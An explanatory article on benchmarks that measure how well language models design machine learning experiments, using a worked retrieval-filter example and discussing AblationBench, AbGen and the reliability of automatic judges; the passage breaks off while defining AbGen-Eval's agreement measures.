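# Measuring how well AI models design machine learning experiments, ablations and baselines

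## What makes a machine learning experiment well designed?

Machine learning researchers test most of their ideas by running programs and comparing the scores. Experiment design is the choice, made before anyone writes the code, of what to run and compare in order to test a hypothesis. A poor choice can waste weeks of computing or, worse, produce a convincing wrong answer. Language models now make some of these choices, either as assistants to researchers or as agents, which use tools over many steps, for example to write and run code. Several groups have published tests of how well models make these choices. The parts of a good design are easiest to see in a small example.

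### One hypothesis, five conditions

Many question-answering systems use retrieval-augmented generation: a search engine fetches passages from a collection such as Wikipedia, and a language model answers from them. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) studied passages that are irrelevant to a question but close to it in meaning, such as a sentence with the birth date of Abraham Lincoln's eldest son when the question is when Lincoln himself was born. A passage's distracting effect is the probability that the model fails to abstain when it is shown only that passage and told to abstain if the passage holds no answer. Passages with a higher score lowered accuracy more, even when the prompt also contained a passage with the right answer. Improving the search with a reranking step, which reorders the results by relevance, did not help, because it pushed the more distracting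 of the irrelevant passages towards the top.

This suggests the hypothesis that filtering out distracting passages makes a question-answering system more accurate. A hypothesis here is a claim that some possible result would contradict. Suppose a team builds a new system with such a filter and also rewrites the prompt. The old system answers 60% of the test questions correctly and the new one 70%. The table gives invented figures for the runs that would show how much of the gain comes from the filter.

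| Condition | Passages the reader sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Old system, default settings | 20 | 60% |
| Old system, tuned as carefully as the new one | 20 | 64% |
| New system, filter off | 20 | 66% |
| New system, 10 irrelevant passages dropped at random | 10 | 69% |
| New system, filter drops 10 irrelevant passages | 10 | 70% |

The old system is the baseline, the existing or simpler method that the new one has to beat. If the team tunes only its own system, it will credit the filter with four points that tuning the old system would also have gained.

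An ablation removes or changes one component of a method to measure what it contributes. Here, that means switching off the filter and leaving the rest of the new system unchanged. Without this test, the two points that came from the rewritten prompt would also be credited to the filter. *InfoGain-RAG* (2025), which presents a real filtering system, includes this comparison. With filtering on, accuracy rose from 73.6% to 76.8% for the reader Qwen2.5-72B and from 71.2% to 74.6% for LLaMA3.1-405B. But an on-off comparison alone doesn't show why accuracy rose. The filter may have picked the right passages to drop, or the reader may do better with fewer passages, whichever ones are dropped.

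### The confound in the filter

Input length is a confound here, meaning a second factor that changes along with the tested one and could explain the result. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put irrelevant text between the evidence and the question. At 30,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Llama-3.1-8B could still recite word for word 970 of 1,000 problems from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%.

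The remedy is a control, a comparison condition that differs from the tested one only in the factor under study. Dropping ten passages at random shortens the input as much as the filter does, so any remaining difference comes from which passages are dropped. In the invented figures, that difference is one point, but a team that left out the control would report four points.

Something close to this happened with real filters. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, ran experiments that separated the length of the context from its mix of passages, and found that the gains from conventional filtering came mainly from the shorter context. Removing distractors paid off substantially only when almost none remained. Their explanation starts from attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the parts of its input against each other. They write the attention left for the passage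 with the answer as

1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c),

where p is the share of strong distractors, a and b are the pull of weak and strong distractors, and c is the pull of all other text. In one setting they plot, a strong distractor pulls about 55 times as hard as a weak one. In a long context, going from no strong distractors to 10% then costs about 84% of the attention on the answer. Going from 100% back down to 50% restores only about 2% of it. Accuracy showed a similar bend. For Qwen2.5-7B on one dataset, 58% of the total loss came with the first tenth of strong distractors, where a straight line would give 10%. So a team that tries a single filter which catches half the distractors could conclude that distraction hardly matters, when a stricter filter would have shown that it does.

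Controls need checking too. In this example, random dropping would remove the passage with the answer half of the time, and the control would then do worse for a reason unrelated to distraction. The last two conditions in the table therefore both always keep that passage. This also hides any mistakes the filter makes, so a claim that the filter helps in everyday use requires a run in which that passage can be dropped.

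Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, found a subtler case. Du and colleagues had also hidden the irrelevant tokens from the model's attention while keeping their positions, and accuracy still dropped, which seemed to isolate the effect of length. Liu tried the same masking on a simple lookup task, finding a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821". With Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 46 points when the filler was masked but did not fall when it was left visible. Liu's explanation is that masking leaves long gaps in position that the model never saw in training, so the control introduced its own confound. At the same length, statements that competed with the evidence reduced accuracy to between 11% and 21%.

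Liu's result seems to conflict with the finding that filters help mainly by shortening the input. Part of the conflict may arise because cutting passages at random removes distractors as well as length, and in the formula a and b both grow with the number of distractor tokens. Random dropping therefore tests whether the filter's selection matters, but not whether length itself does harm. To test that, the team could replace the dropped passages with neutral text of the same length, the kind of visible control that Liu recommends. The choice of filler also matters, because on MMLU at 4,096 tokens the same small model's score fell from 59.1% to 36.0% with blank space, but only to 57.5% with neutral text. Liu's evidence comes mostly from one synthetic task and models of at most 3 billion parameters, so it is less informative about large reader models and real passages.

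### Repeated runs

A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the passages, which passages the random-drop control removes, or a model's starting weights in training. Repeating a run with new seeds shows how much scores vary by chance. If the random-drop control scores between 67% and 71% across five seeds, the filter's one-point lead could be due to chance, and a team that ran each condition once would not know it. Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* when they set random portions of a trained image model's weights to zero. They repeated each level of damage with 100 random selections.

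Repeating an experiment with new seeds does not reduce the error that comes from the choice of test questions. Gao and colleagues used 200 questions per setting, and with that many, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about three percentage points.

### Removing a component or replacing it

Hütten and colleagues trace the term ablation in technical systems to Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, who in the 1970s proposed removing parts of a complex system to learn what each contributed. Engineers had built every part on purpose but still did not know how much each one mattered. The word now covers almost any experiment that varies a method, including changing settings or swapping one component for another. Hütten and colleagues remark that authors often run these experiments to justify a design they have already chosen.

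Removing a component and replacing it test different things. *ReFilter* (2026), which describes a system that weights retrieved text token by token, reports both kinds of ablation. Removing the token-level mask lowered performance by 3.03 points on average, while replacing the token-level filter with a coarser one for whole chunks of text lowered it by 1.11. The removal shows that the system benefits from having some filter, and the replacement shows that a cruder one would keep well over half of the benefit. Replacement is also the only option when the system can't run without the component, but it is harder to design because it needs a sensible substitute. Of the 230 published ablations that *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) collected from 83 papers, 59% modify a component and 41% remove one.

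An ablation's result also depends on whether the part is removed before or after training. Removing the whole encoder from DETR, an object-detection model, before training lowered its average precision by 3.9 points. When Hütten and colleagues zeroed half the weights in the encoder's attention layers after training, a measure of how well the predicted boxes fit the objects fell by 39 points. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but a model can learn to work around a missing part only if it trains without it. If the team trained its reader on filtered passages, switching the filter off at test time would give the reader unfamiliar input and make the filter look more important than it is.

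*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes papers that propose several changes at once without testing each one separately, so readers believe all of them are necessary when only one produced the gain. Its main example is a study by Melis and colleagues, which found that a series of improvements credited to new network architectures came from better tuning of hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training. With equal tuning, the LSTM, a design that had hardly changed since 1997, performed best.

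Lipton and Steinhardt call ablation neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method, and note that it can require too much computing. The filter example shows one of its limitations. If the rewritten prompt already warns the reader about irrelevant passages, removing either the prompt or the filter may not hurt performance, while removing both would. With a limited budget, the designer has to pick the runs likely to be most informative.

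### Design, implementation and interpretation

Reaching a correct finding also takes implementation, which turns the design into working code, and interpretation, which draws a conclusion from the numbers. If an agent carries out the whole filter project and reports no gain, it may have tested too weak a filter, or the design may have been fine but a bug reversed the ranking, so that the filter threw out the useful passages. If the agent reports that the filter added ten points, it may not have thought of the random control, or it may have run the control and ignored the result. A grade for the finished project doesn't separate failures of design, implementation and interpretation. A grade based on final accuracy can fail to measure design at all, because the new system scores 70% whichever of its parts produced the gain.

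Test builders therefore try to keep some of these skills from affecting the score. Abramovich and Chechik divide ablation work into planning and executing, and score only the plan. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of eight AI research tasks, gives every model the same coding agent to implement and run its experiments, so differences in coding skill should have little effect on the score. The tested model still proposes the experiments and interprets the results, so its score combines those two skills.

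### Ways to score a design

One way to score a proposed design is to compare it with a reference design, usually the one used in a published paper, as Abramovich and Chechik do. Human experts can also rate the design. In *AbGen* (2025), a model writes an ablation for a named component and experts score it. A test builder can also start from a known truth, either an established finding or a simulated world with a planted answer, and check whether the model's experiments recover it. The most direct way is to run the experiments and measure the results, as *TasteVal* does, but this requires the compute to run them.

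Matching gives three scores: precision, recall and F1. Say the paper on the filter reports four ablations and a model proposes five, two of which match. Precision is the share of proposals that match the reference, here 2 out of 5, or 0.40. Recall is the share of the reference that the model found, 2 out of 4, or 0.50. F1 is their harmonic mean, twice the product divided by the sum, which gives 0.44. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A model that listed fifty ablations and hit all four would have perfect recall, but a precision of 0.08 and an F1 of 0.15. All three scores are calculated as if the reference were complete, so a sensible control that the authors never ran counts as a wrong answer.

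Deciding whether two ablations match takes judgment, because "run without the filter" and "give the reader every retrieved passage" describe the same ablation. Most large tests use an automatic judge, a language model that grades or matches another model's output. Judges can do well on simple material. Gao and colleagues found that plain text matching rejected 36 correct answers out of 200 on one dataset because of differences such as "3" versus "three". They switched to GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and a manual check of 400 of its verdicts found that it had rejected 17 correct answers. Comparing two experiment designs is harder. Abramovich and Chechik let three models vote, shuffled the order of the ablations and, when matching against a paper's own ablations, hid which list was the reference. The judges' agreement with human annotators still reached only 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance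 and 1 is perfect agreement.

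## Do models propose the ablations that authors ran and reviewers asked for?

AblationBench, which Abramovich and Chechik first posted in July 2025 and revised in November 2026, has two tasks. In the author task, a model reads a machine learning paper up to the end of its method section and proposes up to five ablations. The reference is the set of ablations that the authors reported. In the reviewer task, the model reads a complete submission to ICLR, a machine learning conference that publishes its peer reviews, and names up to two ablations that the paper should have included. The reference is what the paper's reviewers asked for. The model has to choose which component to test, whereas *AbGen* specifies it.

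### Where the reference ablations come from

For the author task, Abramovich and Chechik started with 203 papers, most of them from three earlier benchmarks of research code, and kept the 83 that had an ablation study and public code. They cut each paper after the method section and removed comments and leftover files that could reveal the results. For each ablation in the full paper, human annotators then recorded the component, the action (remove, replace or add), any substitutes, and the metrics. Models write their proposals in the same format. The test set has 62 papers and the development set has 21. The test papers average 3.7 ablations each, or about 230 in all, so the benchmark's total of 230 seems to count only those papers.

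Whether a proposal counts depends partly on the authors' choice of words, because the annotators recorded an experiment only if the authors called it an ablation. If the paper on the distraction filter put its filter-off run in the main results table without calling it an ablation, a model that proposed the run would get no credit. The instructions also told annotators to leave out hyperparameter tuning, but authors sometimes call that an ablation. For example, the references for SmoothNet, a method that smooths jittery estimates of human poses in video, include varying the length of the time window.

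For the reviewer task, Abramovich and Chechik collected about 89,100 reviews of 22,800 ICLR submissions from 2023 to 2025. They kept the reviews containing the letters "ablat" and had GPT-4o pick out those that asked for a specific missing experiment, excluding those that only complained about a lack of ablations. This left 5,960 papers, from which they drew 50 at random for development and 300 for testing. On the development papers, GPT-4o counted the suggestions in a review correctly 88% of the time. More than half of the test papers have only one suggested ablation.

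### How a proposal earns a match

In the author task, a proposal matches a published ablation if both concern the same component and one explicitly allows the action in the other. If the action is to replace or add something, the two lists of substitutes must also share at least one option. The judge is told to reject unclear cases.

Suppose the paper on the filter reports four ablations. One removes the filter, and the others replace the filter with random dropping, the new prompt with the old one, and the model that scores the passages with a smaller one. The table shows how five invented proposals would fare.

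| Model's proposal | Closest published ablation | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the filter with nothing or with a keyword filter | Remove the filter | Yes: replacing it with nothing removes it |
| Replace the new prompt with the old one or a shorter one | Replace the new prompt with the old one | Yes: the lists share an option |
| Remove the scoring model | Replace the scoring model with a smaller one | No: the actions differ |
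| Halve the number of passages fetched | None | No |
| Remove the reranking step | None | No |

Two of the five proposals match, so precision is again 0.40, recall 0.50 and F1 0.44. The benchmark calculates these scores for each paper and averages them across papers.

The model in this example missed the random-drop control, the only run that shows whether the filter picks the right passages. It would have scored the same if it had found that control and missed the prompt ablation instead, because every reference ablation counts equally. A model can also raise its score by listing many substitutes, since one shared option is enough for a match.

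Precision can be low even when the proposals are good. At least half of the test papers report three or fewer ablations. For a paper with three, a model that makes all five allowed proposals, each covering one experiment, gets a precision of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.75 even if it finds all three. In the reviewer task, a model that names two ablations when the reviewers asked for one can get an F1 of at most 0.67. Models could avoid this penalty by proposing fewer ablations, but they tend to propose as many as they are allowed.

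The reviewer task has a looser rule because reviews are often vague. The component must match, but the action and the substitutes need to match only if the reviewer specified them. In an example from the judge's instructions, a reviewer asks for ablations that show the benefit of angular information in a model of molecules. A proposal to remove the angular features matches, even though the reviewer never mentioned removal. The same reviewer's request for evidence that the method scales to larger problems does not count as an ablation.

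### How reliable is the judge?

Three language models judge each match by vote. The author task shuffles the order and hides the labels to guard against bias towards items near the top or towards the published list. In the reviewer task, the judges can identify which text is the review.

Cohen's kappa, which Abramovich and Chechik used to compare the judges with people, is

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c),

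where a is the share of verdicts on which the two agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. If the judge and the annotator each call 40% of cases a match, chance alone gives agreement on 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 52% of them. The reported kappa of 0.62 would then correspond to agreement on about 82% of cases, or roughly one disputed verdict in six.

That figure averages 0.66 for the author task and 0.57 for the reviewer task. On the author task, people accept about 86% of the matches that the judges credit, and the judges find about 91% of the matches that people see. On the reviewer task, these figures are 69% and 77%. False matches and missed matches partly cancel out in an average over hundreds of papers, but a difference of two or three points between models on the reviewer task means little.

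On the reviewer task, Qwen3.5-122B alone agreed with people better than the vote did, with a kappa of 0.63. Abramovich and Chechik still preferred a vote because a model may judge its own proposals too leniently, and some of the judges are also evaluated on the benchmark. Judges also make different kinds of mistakes. In an earlier version of the paper, 51% of o3-mini's errors on the author task were real matches that it missed, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet more often accepted proposals that merely sounded like the reference.

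### The scores

GPT-5.4 had the best average over the two tasks in the November 2026 version, with a recall of 0.45 and an F1 of 0.35. It found a little under half of the reference ablations, and most of its proposals matched none of them. Stronger models were available by then, but that version does not include them, so these scores are weak evidence of what the best current models can do.

Best recall rose from 0.29 in the July 2025 version to 0.45 in the November 2026 revision, but more than half of that rise probably came from changes to the judging. An intermediate version reports a best recall of 0.38 for the same five models as the July 2025 version (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash). The November 2026 revision added new models but also tested new judges, so the remaining 0.07 may not all be due to better models.

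Open-weight models have hardly improved on the reviewer task. Abramovich and Chechik scored accepted and rejected papers separately, and GPT-OSS-120B, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.5 122B had recalls between 0.26 and 0.33. Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, scored 0.31 and 0.33.

### PhD students did better

To compare models with humans, Abramovich and Chechik recruited 15 PhD students in machine learning. Each chose an unfamiliar paper from their own area, spent at least an hour on it and proposed up to five ablations without generative AI. The ten whose answers counted reached an F1 of 0.66 on the author task, compared with 0.43 for the best model on the same papers. That model was Qwen 3.5, according to the appendix, although GPT-5.4 has the best average over both tasks.

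An earlier version, which compared the students with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, splits the gap into recall and precision. The students found 77% of the published ablations and the model found 63%. The difference in precision was larger, at 0.62 for the students and 0.36 for the model. So the model found most of the published ablations, but a larger share of its proposals matched none of them.

The comparison probably makes the students look somewhat better than they were. Abramovich and Chechik excluded five of the 15 student answers because the students had misunderstood the task or the paper, for example by proposing general experiments or leaving placeholder text, but they kept the models' worst answers. The sample was also small, with ten people and one paper each. The papers may have been easier than usual, since Claude's recall was 0.63 on them and about 0.53 (calculated from its reported scores)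 on the full test set. Still, a gap of 23 points in F1 is large, and the students did not know their papers, while a model may have seen the full paper in training.

### Removals, replacements and hyperparameters

Across the models in the earlier version, recall was higher for ablations that remove a component than for those that modify one. For GPT-4o the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01). This is consistent with replacements being harder to design, but the matching rule probably widens the gap. A proposed removal matches a published one if it names the same component, whereas a proposed replacement must also include a substitute from the published list.

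Abramovich and Chechik also read the models' written reasoning on ten papers, five for each task, comparing Llama 3.1 405B with a model that does better on the author task. That second model is labelled Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the earlier version and Qwen 3.5 in the November 2026 version, but at least two of the printed reasoning texts have the same wording in both. One of the labels is almost certainly wrong, so these examples are more useful as illustrations of how models go wrong than as evidence about either model.

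One of the ten papers presents GPT-GNN, a way to pre-train neural networks on graphs by having them generate missing attributes and edges. Its authors ran six ablations. Four removed parts of the method, one swapped the network architecture, and one varied the amount of labelled data. The stronger model proposed the four removals but not the other two. Its other proposals were changes to the masking and sampling, which Abramovich and Chechik consider closer to hyperparameter tuning than to a test of the paper's main ideas.

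Another paper proposes a way to fine-tune a language model without losing its common-sense knowledge. The method finds similar training examples, called nearest neighbours, and uses them to estimate a causal effect. The authors' only ablation replaces this selection with other strategies. The stronger model proposed five ablations, several of which varied settings such as the number of neighbours or the similarity threshold. Those runs would show how sensitive the method is to its settings, but not whether it needs nearest-neighbour selection, because they all keep it.

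This tendency to propose hyperparameter sweeps appeared across models. It is a weakness when a model can run only a few experiments, because a sweep rarely shows which of two explanations accounts for a gain. The scores measure this weakness only roughly, since some of the published reference ablations are themselves sweeps. For example, the references for a paper on imbalanced regression include sweeps over the size and width of a smoothing kernel.

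Llama sometimes made the opposite mistake. For GPT-GNN, it proposed removing the whole pre-training stage, which would show that pre-training helps but not which part of it does. It also suggested comparisons with rival methods and tests on new datasets, which may be useful but are not ablations.

Models also seem poor at choosing how many ablations to propose and which to put first. Abramovich and Chechik found that a ranking score correlated at 0.97 with recall, and suggest that models at least recover the most important ablations first. But both scores rise when a model finds more matches, so we should expect a high correlation even if models order their proposals badly.

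### Why the better author is the worse reviewer

In the earlier version, the models that did best on one task did worst on the other. The table gives their recall with a single prompt. The author-task figures were calculated from the reported averages and reviewer-task scores, so they could be off by a point or two.

| Model | Author task, recall | Reviewer task, recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.53 | 0.23 |
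| o3-mini | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Abramovich and Chechik attribute this to grounding, meaning how closely a model sticks to the text in front of it. Close reading helps in the author task, where the components are all in the method section. In the reviewer task, it seems to lead models to propose ablations of minor details that the paper hasn't tested. For UniPAD, a pre-training method for self-driving cars, the stronger model correctly listed six groups of experiments already in the paper, including masking ratios and rendering techniques. It then proposed varying the resolution of the 3D grid and the weights of the loss terms. Llama overlooked the existing ablations and proposed testing the rendering module and the masking strategy, and one of these two proposals matched a reviewer's request.

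So a model can score higher on the reviewer task by reading less carefully. Reviewers often ask about a paper's main components, and a model that starts from scratch will name those components too, even if the paper has already tested them. In another of the ten papers, one of Llama's two suggestions repeated an existing experiment while the other matched a review. The looser matching rule may also favour broad proposals. But a suggestion to repeat an experiment from the appendix is of little use to an author who wants to know what is missing, and the score includes no extra penalty for it.

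### Agents gained nothing from more steps

Models planned ablations either from a single prompt that asked them to reason before answering or as agents in SWE-agent, which lets a language model open files and run commands over many steps. The agents did no better overall and cost about 1.5 times as much. On the author task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 was eight points higher with the single prompt (p = 0.009), and the agent version cost 2.35 times as much. Longer agent runs did not produce better plans either (the correlation between run length and F1 was −0.09).

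Results on the reviewer task were more mixed. When the models worked as agents, Claude's recall rose from 0.23 to 0.30, Llama's fell from 0.34 to 0.29, and GPT-4o's stayed at 0.32.

These results concern a narrow use of agents. The whole paper fits into a single prompt, so opening its files one by one adds no information, and the agents were instructed not to run extensive operations. An agent could learn something new from its extra steps if it could run a small pilot experiment before committing to a plan, but AblationBench does not test this.

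### Are published ablations a fair answer key?

For some of the ten papers, clearly good proposals scored nothing because the reference lacked them. One paper improves membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data, by making two changes to earlier attacks. Llama proposed testing each change without the other, the standard way to find which one produced the gain. The paper has no formal ablation study and no reviewer had asked for these tests, so neither proposal scored.

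The paper on imbalanced regression introduces two smoothing techniques, one for labels and one for features, but its listed ablations concern the choice of kernel, the loss function and the shape of the data. The stronger model proposed removing each technique separately. Abramovich and Chechik call such ablations relevant, but here too the reference omits them.

They checked 105 proposals to see how often the reference lacked a valuable ablation. Of these, 58 matched the reference and 7 more were valuable ablations missing from it. Counting those seven as correct would raise the share of good proposals from 55% to 62%. This modest change suggests that most unmatched proposals were weaker. Much of the gap to the PhD students would also remain, especially since some of the students' unmatched proposals may have been valuable too.

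This estimate is uncertain, however. The 55% match rate is higher than the F1 scores suggest, so the sample may not be typical. More importantly, nobody ran the proposed experiments, so the judgments of their value are opinions. Running them could have shown that an obvious ablation among the seven judged valuable was uninformative, or that an odd-looking one among the other 40 overturned a paper's explanation.

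For the reviewer task, Abramovich and Chechik found that authors accepted the reviewers' suggestions in 41 of 50 papers. This is evidence that most of the requests were reasonable, although authors who want their paper accepted have a motive to agree with a reviewer. But the reviewers very likely missed some things worth testing, since they made a median of one suggestion per paper. The students' recall of 0.77 shows that a knowledgeable reader can anticipate most of what authors test, but students and authors may also have missed the same things.

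The models may also have seen the answers during training, a problem known as contamination. The papers in the author task are public, some date from 2020, and the model gets the title. A model that remembers the paper's results section could list the ablations without designing anything. For the reviewer task, the earlier version compared submissions from 2025 with those from 2023 and 2024, because the models it tested had not trained on the newer ones. Recall was about the same in both periods, at 0.32 for GPT-4o and 0.23 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

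That check does not rule out contamination in the later results, because the 2025 reviews were public well before GPT-5.4 appeared and the comparison by year covers only the reviewer task. Contamination would normally raise scores, so it cannot easily explain why the models trailed the students. But it could account for part of the difference between older and newer models on the author task. A clean test would need papers published after a model's training ended.

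## How do experts and automatic judges rate the ablations that models write?

Matching gives no credit for a good ablation that a paper's authors never ran. Expert raters can credit it, because they can assess a design on its merits. In *AbGen*, by Zhao, Chen and colleagues, the benchmark names the component, the model designs the ablation, and experts rate the design.

The benchmark has 1,500 examples from 807 natural language processing papers first posted between March and August 2024. (The abstract of the conference version gives earlier figures of 2,000 examples and 677 papers.) For each example, researchers in the field summarized the paper in about 1,850 words, covering the background, the method, and the setup and results of the main experiments, but leaving out everything about ablations. They also wrote up the published ablation as a reference. The model is given the summary and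 has 300 words to state the aim of the ablation and describe the experiment. Unlike in AblationBench's author task, its input includes the paper's main results.

### Three criteria and two rounds of scoring

Experts rate each design from 1 to 5 on three criteria. Importance is how much the ablation would reveal about the component's role in the method. Faithfulness is how well the design fits the paper and avoids contradicting the main experiment's setup. Soundness is whether the description is consistent and clear enough for another researcher to replicate the experiment.

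If the component is the distraction filter, a design that removes the filter and changes nothing else should rate well on importance. It would lose points on faithfulness if it used a reader model that doesn't appear in the paper, and on soundness if it didn't explain which passages the reader gets once the filter is off. None of the criteria explicitly covers confounds, so a plain on-off comparison could get full marks without the random-drop control, although a strict rater might mark it down on importance.

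Raters first score the model's design without seeing the published ablation, so that they don't penalise the design just for being different. After submitting their scores, they see the published version and can adjust the scores if they overlooked something. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often raters changed their scores.

Four raters scored the same 40 designs to test their agreement. Cohen's kappa was 0.74 for importance, 0.78 for faithfulness and 0.71 for soundness, which is high for a five-point scale. But seeing the same published ablation may have made their final scores more similar. In the main study, only one expert rated each design.

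### Models fell furthest behind on faithfulness

Zhao and colleagues collected expert ratings for 18 models on 100 examples each. For comparison, two experts each wrote their own designs for 20 examples from ten papers. The raters scored these 40 designs and the 20 published ones alongside the models' designs, without knowing which was which. The table shows results for the human designs and for some of the models.

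| Source of the design | Importance | Faithfulness | Soundness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 4.65 | 4.93 | 4.83 | 4.80 |
| Published ablations | 4.70 | 4.90 | 4.70 | 4.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 4.23 | 4.00 | 4.11 | 4.11 |
| o4-mini | 4.23 | 3.78 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.26 | 3.43 | 4.00 | 3.90 |
| GPT-4o | 3.88 | 3.67 | 3.91 | 3.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.27 | 3.08 | 3.49 | 3.28 |

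DeepSeek-R1-0528, released in May 2025, was the best model. It trailed the experts by 0.42 points on importance and 0.93 on faithfulness. Faithfulness was the lowest of the three scores for 15 of the 18 models but the highest for the experts. Qwen3-235B had the highest importance score of any model but only 3.43 for faithfulness. So these models often identified what an ablation of the component should reveal, but wrote one that didn't fit the paper.

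The human scores are probably somewhat too high. The two experts had also helped to annotate and check the dataset, so they knew what a reference looked like and may have seen some of the papers before. A rater who scored a published ablation would also have recognised it in the second round, when the same text appeared as the reference. But the gap of 0.69 points between the experts and the best model is too large to be due to chance. If ratings of single designs vary by about a point, the standard errors are about 0.16 for the experts' average and 0.10 for a model's. With standard errors of that size, the difference between DeepSeek-R1-0528 and o4-mini could easily be due to chance.

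These models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since, so the gap may now be smaller. The results don't seem to be limited to language research, since GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored about as well on 27 examples from biomedicine and computer networking as on the original papers.

### Five types of error

Zhao and colleagues examined 100 designs with an average rating below 3 and identified five common types of error. They give an example of each type but don't report how often each occurred.

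Some designs contradict the paper. One paper trains classifiers to detect political bias in news articles, using labels from a published chart that places news outlets on a left-right scale. The component to ablate was the chart's ratings, and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 proposed removing the labels and training on the text alone. But without labels, the classifier has nothing to learn to predict. A workable ablation would have to replace the labels, perhaps with ratings from a different source.

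Other designs are too vague to replicate. For example, Qwen2.5-32B proposed weighting the scores of reward models, which rate other models' answers, by each reward model's confidence. It didn't explain how to measure that confidence or apply the weights.

A design may also cover only part of the component. In the example, from a paper on summarising long documents, a model gets extra information about how the parts of a text relate to each other. Llama 4 Maverick proposed three versions with different amounts of this information. The expert objected that all three include the most basic layer, a yes-or-no map of which parts are connected, so the design never isolates it. This objection is debatable, because the design also has a version with none of this information, and comparing that with the most basic of the three would isolate the layer. A more serious problem is that the component to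 be tested was the "rank effect", apparently the effect of a setting that controls how many parameters the method trains, and the published excerpt of the design doesn't vary that setting.

The example of an insignificant component is also odd, because the benchmark, not the model, chose the component. DeepSeek-R1 had to ablate "sampling-wise tying" in a paper that fits a formula to how models learn from examples in a prompt. The expert faulted the design for testing a minor technical simplification. The model's own mistake seems to be misreading the term. In the paper, tying reduces the number of free parameters in the formula, but the model treated it as a way of training the language models.

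The last type is logical inconsistency. Given the component "MPL", the small DeepSeek model guessed several meanings for the abbreviation and suggested a different ablation for each.

### Short comments helped models repair failed designs

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether models could fix their mistakes. They sampled 20 failed designs from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, though it is unclear whether this was 20 from each or 20 in total. Two experts wrote comments of up to 50 words on what was wrong, the models rewrote their designs, and another expert rated the new versions. The average soundness of GPT-4o's designs rose from 2.0 to 4.6 and their faithfulness from 2.1 to 4.2. Llama's soundness rose from 1.7 to 4.1.

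Ten designs per model are enough to detect a gain this large. If ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the average of ten has a standard error of about 0.3. The cause of the gain is less certain, because the study has no control in which the models rewrite their designs without comments. The designs were chosen because they had scored badly, and some of those low scores were probably bad luck, so a fresh attempt would tend to score better anyway. But luck alone should only bring GPT-4o back to its usual soundness score, which is 3.9 in the main results and 3.3 in the table for the other research fields, and the revised designs scored well above both. A more lenient rater could explain part of that difference, but the comments probably helped a lot.

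However, the experts had already done the difficult task of finding the flaw. The study shows that these models could act on a specific criticism, but not that they could have come up with it. GPT-4o's failed designs already scored 3.9 for importance, so the comments mostly improved fit and clarity.

### The automatic judge barely separated good designs from bad ones

Expert ratings are slow and expensive, so Zhao and colleagues also used GPT-4.1-mini as an automatic judge. It was given the paper's summary, the published ablation and the model's ablation design, and wrote out its reasoning before scoring each criterion from 1 to 5. The table compares its scores with the experts', averaged over the three criteria.

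| Source of the design | Experts' average | Automatic judge's average |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 4.80 | 4.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 4.11 | 4.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.86 | 4.39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.28 | 4.39 |

The expert raters' average scores span 1.5 points, while the automatic judge's span only 0.3. The judge rated the best model level with the human experts, so anyone who relied on it would conclude that models had caught up with experts in mid-2025. It also rated Gemini 2.5 Flash level with the model that the expert raters placed last. The two sets of ratings cover different examples, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference in spread.

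Automatic judges often give high, tightly bunched scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges that rated single answers without a reference. Answers labelled as the better of two often scored above 8 out of 10, but those labelled as the worse scored only slightly lower. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern when it compared judges' scores for AI-generated hypotheses with ratings from 6,749 scientists. The judges' scores clustered in the upper middle of a nine-point scale, and encouraging them to use the extremes made little difference. No judge's scores correlated with the scientists' ratings above 0.35 on any criterion.

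### Ranking models is easier than ranking designs

For a closer look at the judges, Zhao and colleagues turned the 1,800 expert-rated designs into a second benchmark, AbGen-Eval, and tested 14 models as judges on it. They measured agreement in two ways. Picture the experts' scores as a table H, with a row for each of the n examples and a column for each model, and the judge's scores as a matching table M. If C is a correlation coefficient, then

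system-level agreement = C(average of each column of H, average of each column of M)

instance-level agreement = (1/n) × the sum over rows i of C(row i of H, row i of M).

System-level agreement is high if the judge and the experts rank the models similarly after averaging over all examples. Instance-level agreement is high if they give similar rankings to different models' designs for the same component.

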